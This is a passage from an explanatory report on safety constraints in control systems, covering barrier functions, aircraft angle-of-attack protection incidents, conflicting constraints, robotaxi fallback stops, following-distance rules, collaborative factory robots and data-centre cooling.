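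| Task | Noise level | No filter | Filter with linear model | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a fixed position | 5 | 78.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Hold a fixed position | 8 | 85.31% | No solution | 0% |
| Follow a moving target | 5 | 23.31% | 68.08% | 0% |
| Follow a moving target | 8 | 97.33% | No solution | 0% |

At noise level 5, the standard filter prevented every violation when the cart had to hold a position but nearly tripled them when it had to follow a target. The target moved right up to the safety limit, which left little room for error. Yin and colleagues attribute the failure to the filter's short planning horizon, because small corrections that are acceptable in the short term can gradually lead to a state where the cart can't avoid a violation. The inaccurate model probably contributed too. The learned filter had the advantage of being trained on the cart's true dynamics.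 It had no violations in these tests, but that result isn't guaranteed because the researchers' safety certificate applies only to linear systems.

### Barrier functions that nobody has checked

A barrier function guarantees safety only if, in every state of its safe set, the machine can take an action that satisfies the barrier condition. Kim (March 2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that researchers often assume such an action exists without checking. The theorem then amounts to the claim that a machine is safe if some controller can keep it safe. Kim calls an unchecked function a *candidate* barrier function.

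A constraint that checks only the next predicted position can fail when a robot needs time to stop. Many demonstrations don't reveal this problem because they use robots that can stop instantly. Kim simulated such a robot and an arm with three joints, each in 100 random layouts with ten obstacles. Neither ever collided, even when the constraint only required the next predicted position to be clear. A robot with inertia collided in 87–93% of trials under a similar constraint, depending on its speed limit. The constraint checked only 0.02 seconds ahead, and at 1 m/s the robot travels 2 cm in that time but needs 10 cm to stop.

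Kim then gave the robot with inertia a barrier filter suited to it. The filter has two settings, called gains, that control how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. Kim kept them equal. The table shows the share of trials that ended in a collision.

| Gain | Speed limit 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
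| 3 | 0% | 31% | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 68% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

When the barrier function h is the distance to a wall, the filter limits the speed of a robot heading straight for the wall to the gain multiplied by that distance. The robot can brake at 5 m/s², so half a metre from the wall it can stop in time from 2.24 m/s. A gain of 5 allows 2.5 m/s, which is too fast. A gain of 2 allows 1 m/s, less than half the safe speed, and a gain of 1 allows 0.5 m/s. The collision-free settings in the table therefore include a large margin that would be unnecessary if the barrier function accounted for braking distance. Kim did not report travel times, so the study does not show how much the margin slowed the robot.

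A setting with no collisions in 100 trials could still have a true collision rate as high as about 3%. Kim notes more generally that collisions show a setting is invalid, but their absence doesn't show it is valid.

An imperfect filter can still be useful. In another of Kim's simulations, a robot crossed an area with 20 moving obstacles in 500 trials. An ordinary trained policy reached its goal 80.6% of the time, and a policy rewarded for respecting a barrier condition did so 84.4% of the time. Adding a barrier filter raised these rates to 89.2% and 90.2%. All the other trials ended in collisions, so the filters prevented collisions without keeping the robot from its goal. About one trial in ten still ended in a collision, partly because there may be no action that satisfies the conditions for several obstacles at once.

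### A limit enforced on false measurements

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao, Spain, when its stall protection pushed it into a descent. The aircraft's computers limit its angle of attack because the wings stall and lose lift if the angle gets too large. But the aircraft was in no danger of stalling, according to an interim report by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU, 2015).

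1. During the climb, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees.
2. The angle that triggers the protection falls as the aircraft flies faster. As the speed rose, this threshold dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading.
3. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection took effect at once and lowered the nose.
4. The frozen reading did not change as the nose went down, so the computers kept ordering it lower. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute.
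5. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet lower.

The first two sensors had failed in the same way, while the third still worked. The computers used only the first two unless they rejected one of them. They also rejected any reading that differed too much from the average of all three, so they rejected the third sensor's correct reading.

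The pilots had to keep pulling on the stick for most of the next hour, and their handbook had no procedure for the situation. After exchanging messages with technicians on the ground, they switched off one of the units that process the sensor data, which put the flight controls into a mode without the protection. The aircraft then flew normally and landed safely.

A larger safety margin would have made this failure worse. It would have meant triggering the protection at a lower angle, which the frozen reading would have crossed sooner. Margins help against errors of about the size designers expected, but a stuck sensor can be wrong by any amount. The incident does not show that the protection does more harm than good, since the report includes no count of the stalls the protection has prevented.

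*Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), from the European regulator EASA, warns that in the worst case pilots cannot stop the nose-down movement even with the stick fully back, and could lose control of the aircraft. After the incident, EASA required an emergency procedure for switching the protection off, and later the replacement of the sensor types most likely to freeze or jam. By 2018, the protection was still in place, but airlines could drop the procedure for aircraft with newer flight-control computers and approved sensors.

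## What happens when constraints conflict?

Even with accurate sensors and a correct model, a controller can face two limits that no action satisfies. Suppose a self-driving car is moving at 12 m/s (43 km/h) when a person steps into the road 12 m ahead. To stop in time, it must brake at v²/2d = 144/24 = 6 m/s² or more. A van is following closely, and the car's software calculates that the van will hit it if it brakes at more than 4 m/s². If *b* is the braking rate, the constraints are

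b ≥ 6 and b ≤ 4.

No command satisfies both limits. Engineers call such a problem *infeasible*, and an optimiser that treats both limits as hard constraints returns no command, so the designer has to decide in advance what the car will do instead.

### Slack, priority and fallback

One answer is to soften both limits with slack variables, s₁ and s₂, and penalise their squares:

minimise w₁s₁² + w₂s₂²,

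subject to b ≥ 6 − s₁ and b ≤ 4 + s₂.

With equal weights, the car brakes at 5 m/s² and breaks each limit by 1 m/s². If the limit that protects the person has nine times the weight, the car brakes at 5.8 m/s².

A strict order of priority needs two calculations. The program first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important limit. Then, among the actions that achieve that minimum, it picks the one that violates the next limit least. If the person has priority, the car brakes at exactly 6 m/s².

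The designer can also skip the optimisation and program a fixed manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop at 8 m/s², or a gentle stop at 3 m/s² for faults like a failed sensor.

| Method | Braking, in m/s² | Result for the person | Excess over the van's limit, in m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, equal weights | 5 | Hit at 4.9 m/s | 1 |
| Slack, person weighted 9 to 1 | 5.8 | Hit at 2.2 m/s | 1.8 |
| Priority to the person | 6 | Car just stops in time | 2 |
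| Priority to the van | 4 | Hit at 6.9 m/s | 0 |
| Fallback, emergency stop | 8 | Car stops 3 m short | 4 |
| Fallback, gentle stop | 3 | Hit at 8.5 m/s | 0 |

These figures don't include any push from the van. A small slack can have a serious result, since braking only 0.2 m/s² too gently means hitting the person at 2.2 m/s.

With squared slack, a less important limit can also weaken a more important one. If the van were closer and its limit fell to 1 m/s², the car with 9-to-1 weights would brake at 5.5 m/s² and hit the person at 3.5 m/s. Under strict priority, it would still brake at 6 m/s². Penalising the slack itself instead of its square gives the same answer as strict priority here, provided the penalty weight for the person is larger than the one for the van.

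A drawback of strict priority is that any gain on a higher-ranked limit outweighs any loss on a lower-ranked one. A car that ranks every object ahead above every vehicle behind would avoid touching a traffic cone even if that caused a violent rear collision. A fixed fallback is the easiest of the three to check, but it responds the same way to every conflict.

### Why limits that are safe separately can be unsafe together

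When a machine is in two safe sets at once, the action that keeps it in one may take it out of the other.

If the van's limit stays at 4 m/s², the car needs 144/8 = 18 m to stop from 12 m/s. Between 12 and 18 m from the person, it can satisfy either limit but not both. A filter that checks the two safe sets separately detects no problem until the car is 12 m away. A filter that calculates a joint safe set starts braking at 18 m and avoids the conflict. If the person steps out from behind a parked lorry only 12 m ahead, neither filter can meet both limits.

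Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, give three conditions, any one of which guarantees that a barrier filter's optimisation has a solution:

1. There is only one barrier function.
2. The system has no drift, which means that it stands still when its controls are at zero. Standing still doesn't reduce any of the barrier functions, so it satisfies them all.
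3. The slopes of the barrier functions pass an algebraic test. For a safety filter, they always pass if each function responds to the controls independently of the others.

The car meets none of these conditions. It has two barrier functions, it keeps rolling when nobody touches the controls, and both functions depend on the same brake. Steering would give it a second control, so it might be able to go around the person while braking gently.

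The third condition is sufficient but not necessary. A braking minimum of 2 m/s² and a maximum of 4 m/s² fail the test, although braking at 3 m/s² satisfies both. The analysis also assumes that the controls can be as strong as necessary. Real brakes have limited force, so a machine that meets the first or third condition may still have no safe action.

Sometimes a robot can satisfy every constraint but make no progress. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction heads into a right-angled corner at 45 degrees to each wall. With only one wall, it could slide along at about 70% of its original speed, but the two walls together stop it. Reis and colleagues show where overlapping boundaries can create such stopping points, in addition to the deadlocks that a single constraint can cause.

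A safety proof can also be empty, because the statement "every permitted motion is safe" is true even when there are no permitted motions. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding conditions under which a motion exists. It extends multiple barrier functions to machines whose motion changes abruptly, such as a pendulum that hits a wall.

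### Soft limits that give way and recover

Conflicts are easier to resolve when one of the limits is only a preference. Suppose a ship should stay within 10 m of its planned route but must keep 20 m away from other vessels, and a boat is moored 5 m from the route. Mehdifar, Bechlioulis and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Robust Closed-Form Control for MIMO Nonlinear Systems*, designed a control law for such cases. It widens the 10 m corridor only when keeping to it would push the ship towards the 20 m limit, and narrows it again afterwards.

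The system provably never breaks the hard limit. It also meets the soft limit within a time the designer chooses, as long as the two limits are compatible and the system does not deadlock. The controller needs no optimisation while it runs, and it doesn't need to know the ship's mass or friction. However, it must measure the full state and have independent control over every direction of motion. An ordinary car can't move sideways, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. The work also doesn't cover conflicts caused by a motor or brake reaching its maximum.

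In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) instead limit how long a system may break a soft constraint. Their program calculates the starting states from which the system can reach its goal, even in the worst wind, without breaking a hard constraint or exceeding the time allowed for breaking the soft one. If that time is zero, the soft constraint becomes hard.

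Their simpler example is a vehicle that must land within one second. Its recommended maximum speed is 10 m/s and its structural limit is 15 m/s. At 10 m/s it can descend only 10 m in that second, so landing in time from any higher requires exceeding the recommended speed.

The other example is a 60-tonne airliner without engine power, less than 40 m above the ground. Its hard speed limits are 61 m/s, below which it stalls, and 83 m/s. The recommended range leaves a margin of 5 m/s at each end. From above about 22 m, the aircraft could land safely only by leaving the recommended range, so enforcing that range as a hard limit would have ruled out every safe landing from those heights. However, the analysis uses a form of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which suits only small models like this one, with three state variables.

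### The final seconds of flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost nearly all thrust from both engines. The captain landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. The aircraft had the same kind of angle-of-attack protection that later pushed the A321 near Bilbao into a descent. On flight 1549 the sensors gave correct readings, and the protection both helped and hindered the landing.

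The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2010) reconstructed the descent from flight data and an Airbus simulation. For the last 200 feet, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that keeps a proper margin above a stall. The protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. Below 100 feet, the captain pulled the stick back to raise the nose and soften the impact, and he pulled it all the way back for the last 50 feet.

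The protection weakened these commands. At touchdown the angle of attack was between 13 and 14 degrees, although the maximum for the aircraft's weight and flap setting was 17.5. According to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the protection "inhibited the flare", the final raising of the nose.

The NTSB credited the protection with letting the captain pull fully back without risking a stall. It also praised his early decision to start the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, partly because it kept the protection working. The NTSB linked the hard impact and fuselage damage mainly to the low speed, which it attributed partly to stress and workload. It recommended teaching pilots that the protection can weaken their commands, and did not recommend removing it.

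The cockpit warnings conflicted too. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but its designers gave terrain warnings priority so that pilots would not hear several alerts at once. Terrain warnings sounded 15 times between 300 feet and the water, and the low-speed warning never sounded. The NTSB concluded that the terrain warnings had probably suppressed it.

This order makes sense in ordinary flight, when unexpected terrain is usually the more urgent danger. But the crew already knew they were about to touch the surface and needed to know that they were too slow. A separate checklist for landing on water included a step to switch off the terrain alerts. The checklist the crew was using did not, and they would not have had time to reach such a step anyway.

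### Hard limits and limits a pilot can override

Airbus designed the A320 so that, in normal operation, the pilot can't exceed its angle-of-attack limit with the stick. Boeing designed the 777's controls to become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

The case for hard limits is that a pilot avoiding a mountain or escaping a sudden downdraught can pull the stick fully back at once. The computer then finds a steep but safe climb faster than a person could by feel. A frightened or distracted pilot also can't stall the aircraft by pulling too hard.

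The case for an override is that designers can't foresee every emergency. Sensors may also be wrong, as they were on the A321. Mballo and colleagues give the example of helicopter engines, which have torque and temperature limits that reduce wear. A pilot may need to exceed these limits briefly in a forced landing.

Whether an override is useful depends on what happens beyond the limit. Exceeding a torque limit gives the pilot more power but damages the engine, while exceeding the stall angle only reduces lift. An override on flight 1549 could have given the captain access to the unused 3.5 degrees, but he would have had to stop before the stall. He believed he was keeping a safe speed when he was well below it, so the flight is a weak case for leaving that judgement to the pilot.

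### Stopping as a fallback

Driverless cars often stop when they can't find a safe action, because a stationary car can't run into anything and needs no further plan. But stopping is safe only if the car stops in a suitable place and doesn't have to stay there long.

Moving to a suitable place to stop is sometimes dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). In a recall notice the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay still after a similar crash.

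It is reasonable to require a car to clear the road after a scrape, but to stay still when someone may be under it. The robotaxi followed the wrong rule because it misjudged the collision. Ranking "stay still" above "clear the road" would have helped only if the car had detected the person or treated its uncertainty as a reason not to move.

The opposite problem occurred on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve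 round them.

Waymo had adopted the confirmation rule when its fleet was small, and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. But such a rule can fail suddenly once requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose the workers can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 15 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to answer. Waymo's real capacity is unknown because, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the company declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it had for each car.

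SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, gives the fullest account. It cites Waymo's figures of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. (SFCTA's "over 1500" stalled robotaxis is probably a count of stoppages.) In 96% of the stoppages the car eventually drove on by itself, which leaves up to 64 cars that someone had to collect.

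Some of these stoppages delayed emergency services. One stalled car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. At a hearing covered in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFMTA's records confirm only three cases that affected the fire department. However, the agency warns that its staff were too busy to record everything and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

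A stop that is safe for one car can be unsafe when hundreds of cars stop at once. Some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and remote workers treat each car separately. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager explains that the company can now notify the whole fleet of an outage, so cars at dark junctions no longer need to request help.

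Another mass stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 Baidu Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road and that police blamed a "system failure". Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops that stranded some passengers on an expressway. There were minor collisions but no injuries. The fallback may have worked as designed in each car, but stopping in a fast lane exposes passengers to the traffic behind them.

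In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some had blocked ambulances, while others had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. Stopping more often might keep cars out of emergency scenes, but it would not keep them from blocking ambulances, so a car has to recognise the situation before it can apply the right rule.

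Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that safety tests should cover these exceptions. Manufacturers would have to state when a car may act alone, when it must stop and who may override it, and then demonstrate each case. SFMTA wants operators to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and rehearse them with the city.

### Are the constraints at fault?

Most of these conflicts would remain without the explicit limits. A car trained only with penalties would still have a person 12 m ahead and a van close behind, and its penalty weights would determine which collision it risked. Regulators can examine a stated order of priority more easily than a set of weights.

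The power cut is better evidence against a constraint, because Waymo's own confirmation rule produced the backlog. The extra precaution reduced both performance and public safety. But Waymo fixed the problem by giving the cars more information and relaxing the rule during known outages, while still requiring them to treat dark lights as four-way stops. The rule's scope was wrong, since it covered the risk at each junction but not the number of simultaneous requests for help.

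The terrain warnings on flight 1549 had the wrong priority for a water landing, and the Cruise car applied a rule meant for a different kind of collision. The 3.5 unused degrees of angle of attack are harder to excuse, because the angle-of-attack protection itself made them unavailable. That is a drawback of how Airbus enforced the limit, though the NTSB did not establish how much those degrees would have softened the impact.

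Each new limit also makes conflicts more likely. Ten limits form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 form 190, not counting conflicts among three or more. This is a good reason to keep the list of hard limits short, test them together, and treat margins and preferences as soft constraints. It is a weaker argument against having any hard limits, because accident investigations rarely record when a limit prevented an accident.

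## What cars, factory robots and cooling plants show

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and laboratory robots. Researchers have also measured or realistically simulated how self-driving cars, factory robots and cooling plants working under explicit limits affect traffic, production time and energy use. Few of these studies compare a constrained machine with an unconstrained one, so the meaning of each figure depends on what the researchers compared.

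### A rule for following distance

In 2017, engineers at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, proposed a set of limits called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, as long as other drivers behave within stated assumptions. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in a crash, because no car can guarantee that, as *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) explains. A car with others on every side can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and a rule against being in that position would keep it off busy motorways.

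Its simplest rule covers one car following another in the same lane. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max,

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols have the following meanings:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards.
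- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during its response time. It must then brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

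The car-following rule never requires a car to speed up because another is approaching from behind. A car can therefore calculate a separate limit for each neighbour and obey the strictest. In the earlier example of a pedestrian ahead and a van close behind, the van's driver would be responsible for the gap, so the car could brake for the pedestrian without breaking the rule, though the van might still hit the car.

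### Following distance and road capacity

If all the vehicles in a lane travel at speed v and keep the same gap, the lane carries

3,600·v / (gap + vehicle length)

vehicles an hour. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a one-second gap is 25 m. Each 5 m vehicle then takes up 30 m of road, and the lane carries 3,000 vehicles an hour. With a two-second gap it carries about 1,640, or 45% fewer.

The RSS gap depends on assumptions about braking and response time. Suppose the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and can always brake at 6 m/s², while the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². The table shows the gap at 25 m/s when one of these assumptions changes.

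| Assumption | Smallest gap | Gap in seconds | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 m | 1.2 | 2,570 |
| Rear car responds in 1 second | 48 m | 1.9 | 1,710 |
| Rear car guarantees only 4 m/s² | 58 m | 2.3 | 1,420 |
| Rear car guarantees 8 m/s² | 16 m | 0.6 | 4,300 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 69 m | 2.8 | 1,210 |

The same rule can therefore allow more traffic than a one-second gap or less than a two-second gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a higher b_max protects against more drivers but, in the extreme case, requires a car to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, so traffic cannot flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, and suggest that automated cars could have different values from human drivers because the cars usually respond faster and brake more effectively.

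With the values in the first row, the lane can carry the most traffic, 2,700 vehicles an hour, at 16 m/s. Slowing from 25 to 16 m/s would raise capacity by 5%, but each journey would take 56% longer. Whether the rule reduces performance at a given speed therefore depends partly on whether the road's operator measures it by capacity or by journey time.

These figures assume identical cars in steady motion, and simulations of mixed traffic give less uniform results. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, varied the share of cars with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. With a suitable driving strategy, each extra percentage point of these cars raised capacity by about 0.3%. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) measured how many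 vehicles could enter a simulated road network in an hour. Connected automated cars raised this number in some simulations once there were enough of them, but in others they lowered it significantly until they made up most of the traffic.

Safe gaps can reduce capacity most where traffic merges, because a joining car needs a gap both ahead and behind. *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022) simulated a motorway with signals that control when cars join from the slip roads. Capacity fell downstream of one slip road, mainly because of safe following distances and the low speed of the merging cars. The fall was on average 15% worse with one signal policy than with another that used more accurate traffic measurements. Better control of the merging cars recovered some capacity without removing the safety constraints.

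These simulations used their own driving models, so they do not show how RSS would affect real traffic. Human drivers may also respond to automated cars in ways that change the result. *Beyond behavioural change* used recordings from Lyft's automated cars to study why people follow automated cars more closely than they follow human drivers. It found that all three explanations it tested contributed, and it stressed the importance of steady, uniform driving. If an automated car leaves a gap 0.3 seconds longer than a person would, and the driver behind it leaves one 0.3 seconds shorter, the effects on capacity cancel out, but the driver behind has less time to react.

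### Crash rates of automated cars

A car that always keeps a safe gap should rarely hit the vehicle in front. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, using the number of crashes per million miles that were serious enough to report to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by car insurers, published it in July 2026.

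| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

The large drop in rear-end collisions would be expected from a strict following rule. But Waymo's cars also never get tired, drunk or distracted, and the study did not separate these advantages from the effect of any particular limit. Even if human drivers followed Waymo's cars more closely, those cars were not hit from behind at a higher rate than human-driven cars.

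The comparison depends on some judgement, because automated fleets have to report many minor incidents that a human driver would not. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each driverless crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 22% of the crashes across all the highly automated vehicles in the data were, or might be, reportable to the police.

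KFBK News Radio's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026) describes a study by Hunter College and the non-profit Open Plans that reached the opposite conclusion for New York. Waymo had driven fewer miles there than the city's human-driven cabs, and a crash rate based on few miles is unreliable. A fleet with two crashes per million miles would average one crash in half a million miles, but it has about a one-in-four chance of having two or more, which would at least double its measured rate. The larger comparison is therefore stronger evidence, although it may not apply to New York.

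Evidence about deaths takes longer to collect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye put the human rate at about one fatal crash per million hours of driving, or per 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. A fleet with exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal crash. They used this problem to argue for explicit rules that they could prove in advance, since any software change could mean restarting the whole test.

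These crash figures leave out the time lost to caution, both in slower journeys and in the delays that robotaxis cause when they stop in traffic.

### Robots that slow down near people

For factory robots, the usual equivalent of a following distance is *speed and separation monitoring*. A sensor measures how close the nearest person is, and the robot slows down or stops to keep a protective distance. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the typical arrangement of three fixed zones. The robot works at full speed when the person is in the outer zone, slows down when they are in the middle zone, and stops when they are in the inner one.

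The standard formula for the protective distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person could walk before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the zone before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

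*Safe physical HRI* (2019) reports that a real arm took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. At the default assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the distance a person would cover in that time, S_h, was 1.6 × 0.53 = 0.85 m. An arm approaching at 1 m/s would add 0.1 m before reacting and about 0.2 m while braking. Nearly three-quarters of the total distance, excluding the allowances for sensing, would therefore come from the assumption that the person is walking straight at the robot. If a sensor could establish that the person would approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, S_h would fall to 0.27 m.

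The main international standard for robot safety, ISO 10218, now includes this kind of protection. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition did not address robots that work alongside people. In 2016, a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set limits on speed, force and pressure for these robots, and the 2025 edition incorporates much of that specification. The new edition also requires designers to consider foreseeable misuse and adds cybersecurity requirements, since someone who gains access to a networked robot could change its safety settings.

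### Fixed zones and moving ones

A fixed zone has to be large enough for the worst case, but a larger zone doesn't always make a robot less productive. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the condition for a zone of radius R around a robot moving at speed v:

R ≥ v·t + 1.6(t + v/a) + v²/2a + C,

where t is the reaction time of the safety system, a is the robot's braking rate, and distances are in metres. Suppose t is 0.2 seconds, a is 5 m/s² and C is 0.4 m. A robot moving at 1 m/s then needs a radius of 1.34 m, and one moving at 2 m/s needs 2.16 m. The faster robot needs about 2.6 times as much floor space if the zone is circular, so passers-by walk into it more often and stop the robot.

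The best size for a robot's safety zone depends on how many people walk past. If each stop wastes 10 seconds, and a smaller zone forces the robot to work at a speed that loses 5% of its output, the smaller zone increases total output only if it prevents more than about 18 stops an hour.

| Passing traffic | Stops per hour, large zone | Output lost, large zone | Stops per hour, small zone | Output lost, small zone |
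|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 30 | 8.3% | 6 | 6.7% |
| Quiet | 10 | 2.8% | 2 | 5.6% |

The small zone is better in the busy factory and the large one in the quiet factory. When engineers install a robot, they usually don't know how many people will pass by. Bajrami and colleagues therefore put cameras in two working robot cells and recorded people's movements over several shifts. Their program replayed the recordings against each permitted zone, counted the stops that zone would have caused, and recommended the zone with the lowest total loss.

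In one cell, the recommended safety distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m and still met the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the test. A safety engineer had to approve each change, and the cameras did not control the robots. A camera error could therefore worsen a recommendation but not disable the protection.

The 9% gain is relative to the cells' earlier safety settings, not to robots without any. It suggests that the original zones reduced output more than the safety requirement made necessary. Two cells are too few to show how common this is, and confidentiality agreements kept the researchers from publishing the full data. Oversized zones may also stay in place for a long time, because changing an approved zone requires a new risk assessment.

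Moving zones can save more time, at least in the laboratory. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Scalera and colleagues in which the safety zones changed continuously with the robot's motion. Tasks took up to 60.8% less time than with fixed zones, and up to 26.5% less than with another method that also adjusted its zones. The system always had the person's location, but real sensors can fail to detect people behind equipment.

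Better prediction of a person's movement can also prevent needless stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, note that standard filters assume the person keeps moving at a constant speed. Their barrier function also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance that would remain between person and robot if the robot had to stop. The version of their method that adjusted the robot's speed and kept it near its planned path had a 63% lower average path error than the version that made larger evasive movements. Both versions enforce the distance rule, so the comparison does not measure how much the rule itself reduces performance.

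### A production line without fences

A fenced robot can work at full speed while everyone is outside, but it normally has to stop when someone enters to load parts. The robot company Neuromeka tested an alternative on an electric-motor production line. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes two robot arms that inserted cables into motors and soldered them. A laser scanner monitored the surrounding space, and a neural network identified obstacles. The arms slowed when something entered an outer zone and stopped when it entered an inner one.

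The robot arms made 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes. Excluding safety pauses and slowdowns, each motor took 159 seconds. Including pauses for people and materials, the average was about 172 seconds, 8% longer. This comes closer than most field data to comparing a robot with and without its safety stops. But some of the extra time may have been spent loading materials, which a fenced robot would also need, and the test covered only one shift.

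Experienced workers took 141 seconds per motor, so the robot was slower even without its pauses. But workers in Korea take a 10-minute break after every 50 minutes of work, which raises their average to about 169 seconds. The robot's output over a full shift would therefore be close to a person's.

The larger gain comes from the worker doing other jobs while the robot solders. One person used to run a dipping machine, solder the cables and test the finished motors, which took 319 seconds per motor, including 163 for soldering. With the robot soldering, the other two jobs take 156 seconds. If the worker and the robot could work fully in parallel, the line could finish a motor about every 172 seconds, limited by the robot's speed.

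The safety zones slow the robot down, but they also let someone load and unload it every 12 to 15 minutes without opening a fence. Neuromeka's test didn't compare this robot with a fenced one on the same line, which would be a fair comparison if it included the time lost whenever someone opened the gate.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In a cooling plant, a controller can save energy by adjusting pumps, fans and *chillers*, the machines that cool the water. Limits on the controller protect the equipment and keep rooms or computers from overheating. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to data-centre staff. Two years later, they let a new version control the cooling directly.

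Gamble and Gao (2018) describe the method in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discarded actions that would break the safety constraints or had uncertain results, then chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checked that action against its own limits before carrying it out. Staff could take over at any time, and the plant could return to its ordinary rules automatically.

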